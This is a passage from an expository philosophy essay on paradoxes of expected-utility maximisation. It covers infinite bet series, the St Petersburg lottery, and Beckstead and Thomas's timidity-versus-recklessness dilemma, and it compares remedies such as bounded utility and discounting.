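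They hold that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence, that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents that can't bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory. For instance, it would excuse the causal maximiser that pays \$0.20 to cancel tomorrow's offer of two boxes, since that agent could have kept its money if it had been able to bind itself. Anyone who thinks the payment shows a fault in the causal rule can't use this principle to defend Eve.

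When Eve takes a piece, no option open to her at that moment has higher expected utility, so the guarantee holds for each of her choices. But the wider result about keeping to plans, which covers only decisions with finitely many stages, fails here.

### Good bets that add up to a certain loss

Eve's utilities all lie between −10 and 1. When stakes can grow without limit, the same thing can happen with ordinary-looking bets. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss McGee's series of bets on when a fair coin first lands tails. The example assumes that the agent's utility is linear in dollars.

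| | Toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (chance 1/4) | Toss 3 (chance 1/8) | Toss 4 (chance 1/16) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | 21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 45 | 0.0625 |
| All the bets, without end | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The later bets continue the pattern, so bet 5 loses 46 if the first tails comes on toss 4. Bet 1 also loses 1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability 0. Every bet is favourable, and their expected utilities add up to 2. Yet an agent that accepts them all is certain to lose 1, because whichever bet wins, the next one loses slightly more.

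The expected utility of a package of finitely many bets is the sum of the bets' expected utilities. With infinitely many bets and no limit on the stakes, this equality can fail. The first $n$ bets together are worth $2 - 1/2^n$, so an agent choosing a whole package is in Eve's position. It should accept a large finite number of bets, but no number is best.

### The St Petersburg lottery

If utility has no upper limit, a single gamble can cause trouble. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel's, raised the problem in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on flip $n$, the player gets a prize with utility $2^n$. The expected utility is

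$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty.$$

An ideal maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play the St. Petersburg game, although it has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4. The prizes were originally money, and Daniel Bernoulli's idea that each extra ducat adds less utility deals with that version. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that larger prizes restore the problem, so the modern version states them in utility.

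Every prize is finite, so the agent prefers a new ticket to any prize it wins. If it wins 1,024, it will trade the whole prize for another game, even though it has a 99.8% chance of winning less in that game. If it can always trade again, it never keeps a prize.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no possible outcome could be worth exactly as much as the ticket. The ticket is worth more than any finite amount, so an equally valuable outcome would have to be better than every finite amount. But an agent that had such an outcome would lose by exchanging it for the ticket, because the ticket always yields a finite amount.

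They then show how a woman called Lin, whose utility is linear in dollars, makes a foreseeable loss. Lin has a St Petersburg ticket, A. Someone across town offers her \$100 plus ticket B, for a separate game of the same kind, in exchange for A. The ride costs \$50, so swapping would leave her with B plus \$50. She prefers that to A, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid \$16. She now prefers A, which is worth more to her than any sum of money, so she keeps it and goes home \$50 poorer. The same would have happened whatever B had paid.

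Foresight would have kept Lin at home, but in a variant of the case it costs her money. This time the trader will come to her, tell her what A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A and \$100. She knows that she will accept once she hears the figure, whatever it is. For now, she would rather lose \$50 than make that trade, so she pays \$50 to avoid the meeting. She does this even though she could have heard the figure, refused the offer and kept A without paying anything.

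Lin is paying to avoid information. Good's theorem rules this out for maximisers only if expected utilities are finite, as they are in ordinary decisions. Here the expected utilities on both sides of the theorem's inequality are infinite, so the inequality holds without showing that looking is harmless.

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to violations of an infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if an agent prefers one option to another given each possible fact on a list, it should prefer that option before it learns which fact is true, even if the list is infinite. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and A given any result for B. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each option to the other, which is impossible, so she violates it.

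Arntzenius and colleagues would reply that Lin, like Eve, suffers only because she can't bind herself. Russell and Isaacs answer that every plan open to Eve is dominated, meaning that some other plan is sure to do at least as well and might do better. Lin, however, had an undominated plan, which was to keep A and her \$50. They add that if the inability to bind oneself excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate the ordinary, finite sure-thing principle. This reply is strong against anyone who accepts that principle because it prevents foreseeable losses, but weaker against someone who accepts it for other reasons.

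The lottery can matter even to an agent who is never offered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek and Smithson's point that any option with some chance of leading to the lottery, however small, has infinite expected utility. If every option has such a chance, they all tie, and an ideal maximiser may take any of them, including burning its savings. The guarantee still holds, since no other option has higher expected utility, but it no longer protects the agent.

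### What would a remedy cost?

One remedy is to cap utility. If no prize is worth more than $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion), the first 40 terms of the sum are 1 each and the rest add up to 1, so the lottery is worth 41.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. Unbounded utility is a problem for theories of this kind because it can conflict with their continuity condition. If an agent ranks a utility of 10 between 0 and the St Petersburg lottery, continuity requires some mixture of 0 and the lottery to be exactly as good as 10. No such mixture exists, because any mixture with a positive chance of the lottery has infinite expected utility, and a mixture with no chance of it is worth 0.

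A drawback of limiting utility is that further gains hardly matter beyond some point. Arntzenius and colleagues defend Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them. McGee objects that, if utility has a limit, we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, as long as those years start far enough in the future. This objection assumes that the chocolate adds the same utility however happy the rest of one's life is.

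Russell and Isaacs propose a weaker restriction, which forbids any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some baseline. It allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, so someone could prefer any chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. But the restriction still rules out Methuselah's case, and Russell and Isaacs say they don't know what to think about it.

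Another remedy is to discount later utility, as Everitt and colleagues do in their theorems about self-modification, which also limit utility at each step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, whatever happens from step $t$ onwards can change the total by at most $\gamma^{t-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, everything from step 100 onwards can change it by at most 0.0003. Such an agent can't have a goal like Eve's, in which a large penalty depends on the whole endless sequence and no finite part of it determines whether the penalty applies. The theorems therefore don't show that an agent with unbounded or undiscounted utility would keep its goal. The drawback of discounting is that the agent gives almost no weight to the distant future.

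Some philosophers would discount small probabilities instead. A crude version ignores every outcome with a chance below 1 in 1,000, which leaves only the first nine terms of the St Petersburg sum and makes the lottery worth 9. But an agent following this rule would ignore every prize in a draw with 10,000 equally likely prizes. A better version needs a principled way of grouping outcomes, and an agent that uses even that version no longer maximises expected utility.

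We could also refuse to consider such problems. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St Petersburg lottery is a liar, because no bank could cover every prize. He was probably right, but an agent that thinks there is any chance the offer is honest still assigns it infinite expected utility. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on infinite decisions a "craven line of retreat" and would use it only as a last resort.

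None of these remedies solves every problem.

| Remedy | Naming a number below 1 | Satan's Apple | St Petersburg lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | No | No | Yes |
| Discounting, with a limit at each step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only finitely many options | Yes | Yes | No |

Limiting the number of options doesn't help with the lottery because there are only two: a certain prize and a ticket with infinitely many possible outcomes.

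### Must a maximiser be timid or reckless?

Bounded utility avoids infinite expectations, but in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that both bounded and unbounded value have consequences that are hard to accept, even when every gamble has finitely many outcomes.

In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of surviving the night.

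The table compares an agent that values every year equally with one whose utility for $x$ years is $x/(x+100)$, which is always below 1.

| Swaps | Years on the ticket | Chance of getting them | Expected years | Expected bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.4990 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 994,015 | 0.9939 |
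| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | Under 1 in $10^{21}$ | About $10^{49{,}978}$ | Almost 0 |

The first agent makes every swap. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. The second agent stops after five swaps and would refuse the sixth however many years the devil offered, because even a utility of 1 wouldn't make up for the slightly lower chance. They call a theory *timid* if it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in probability.

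A theory that isn't timid implies that each swap in a series is an improvement, even if the series takes the probability as close to zero as you like. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is then better than the first, so the theory is reckless. A theory can avoid being either timid or reckless only by denying transitivity, which an ideal maximiser can't do because it ranks options by a number. So the maximiser must be timid if its utility stays below some limit however many years of life are added, and reckless if it doesn't.

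Timid and reckless theories both have further problems. A timid theory can make the right choice depend on people we can't affect. Suppose that the total value of $n$ lives is $n/(n+100)$, and that we can either save 100 people for certain or take a 30% chance of saving 1,000. If nobody else exists, the certain rescue is better, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.27 for the gamble. If 10,000 people are living on a distant planet, the gamble is better, because the total is so close to its limit that each extra life adds almost the same value over this range. Reckless theories conflict with plausible dominance principles, as in Lin's case. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that such theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff.

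Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent is unsure which kind of theory is right and handles this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory will make the agent reckless. An unbounded utility scale stays unbounded even when it is given a small weight, so a large enough prize will outweigh the timid theories.
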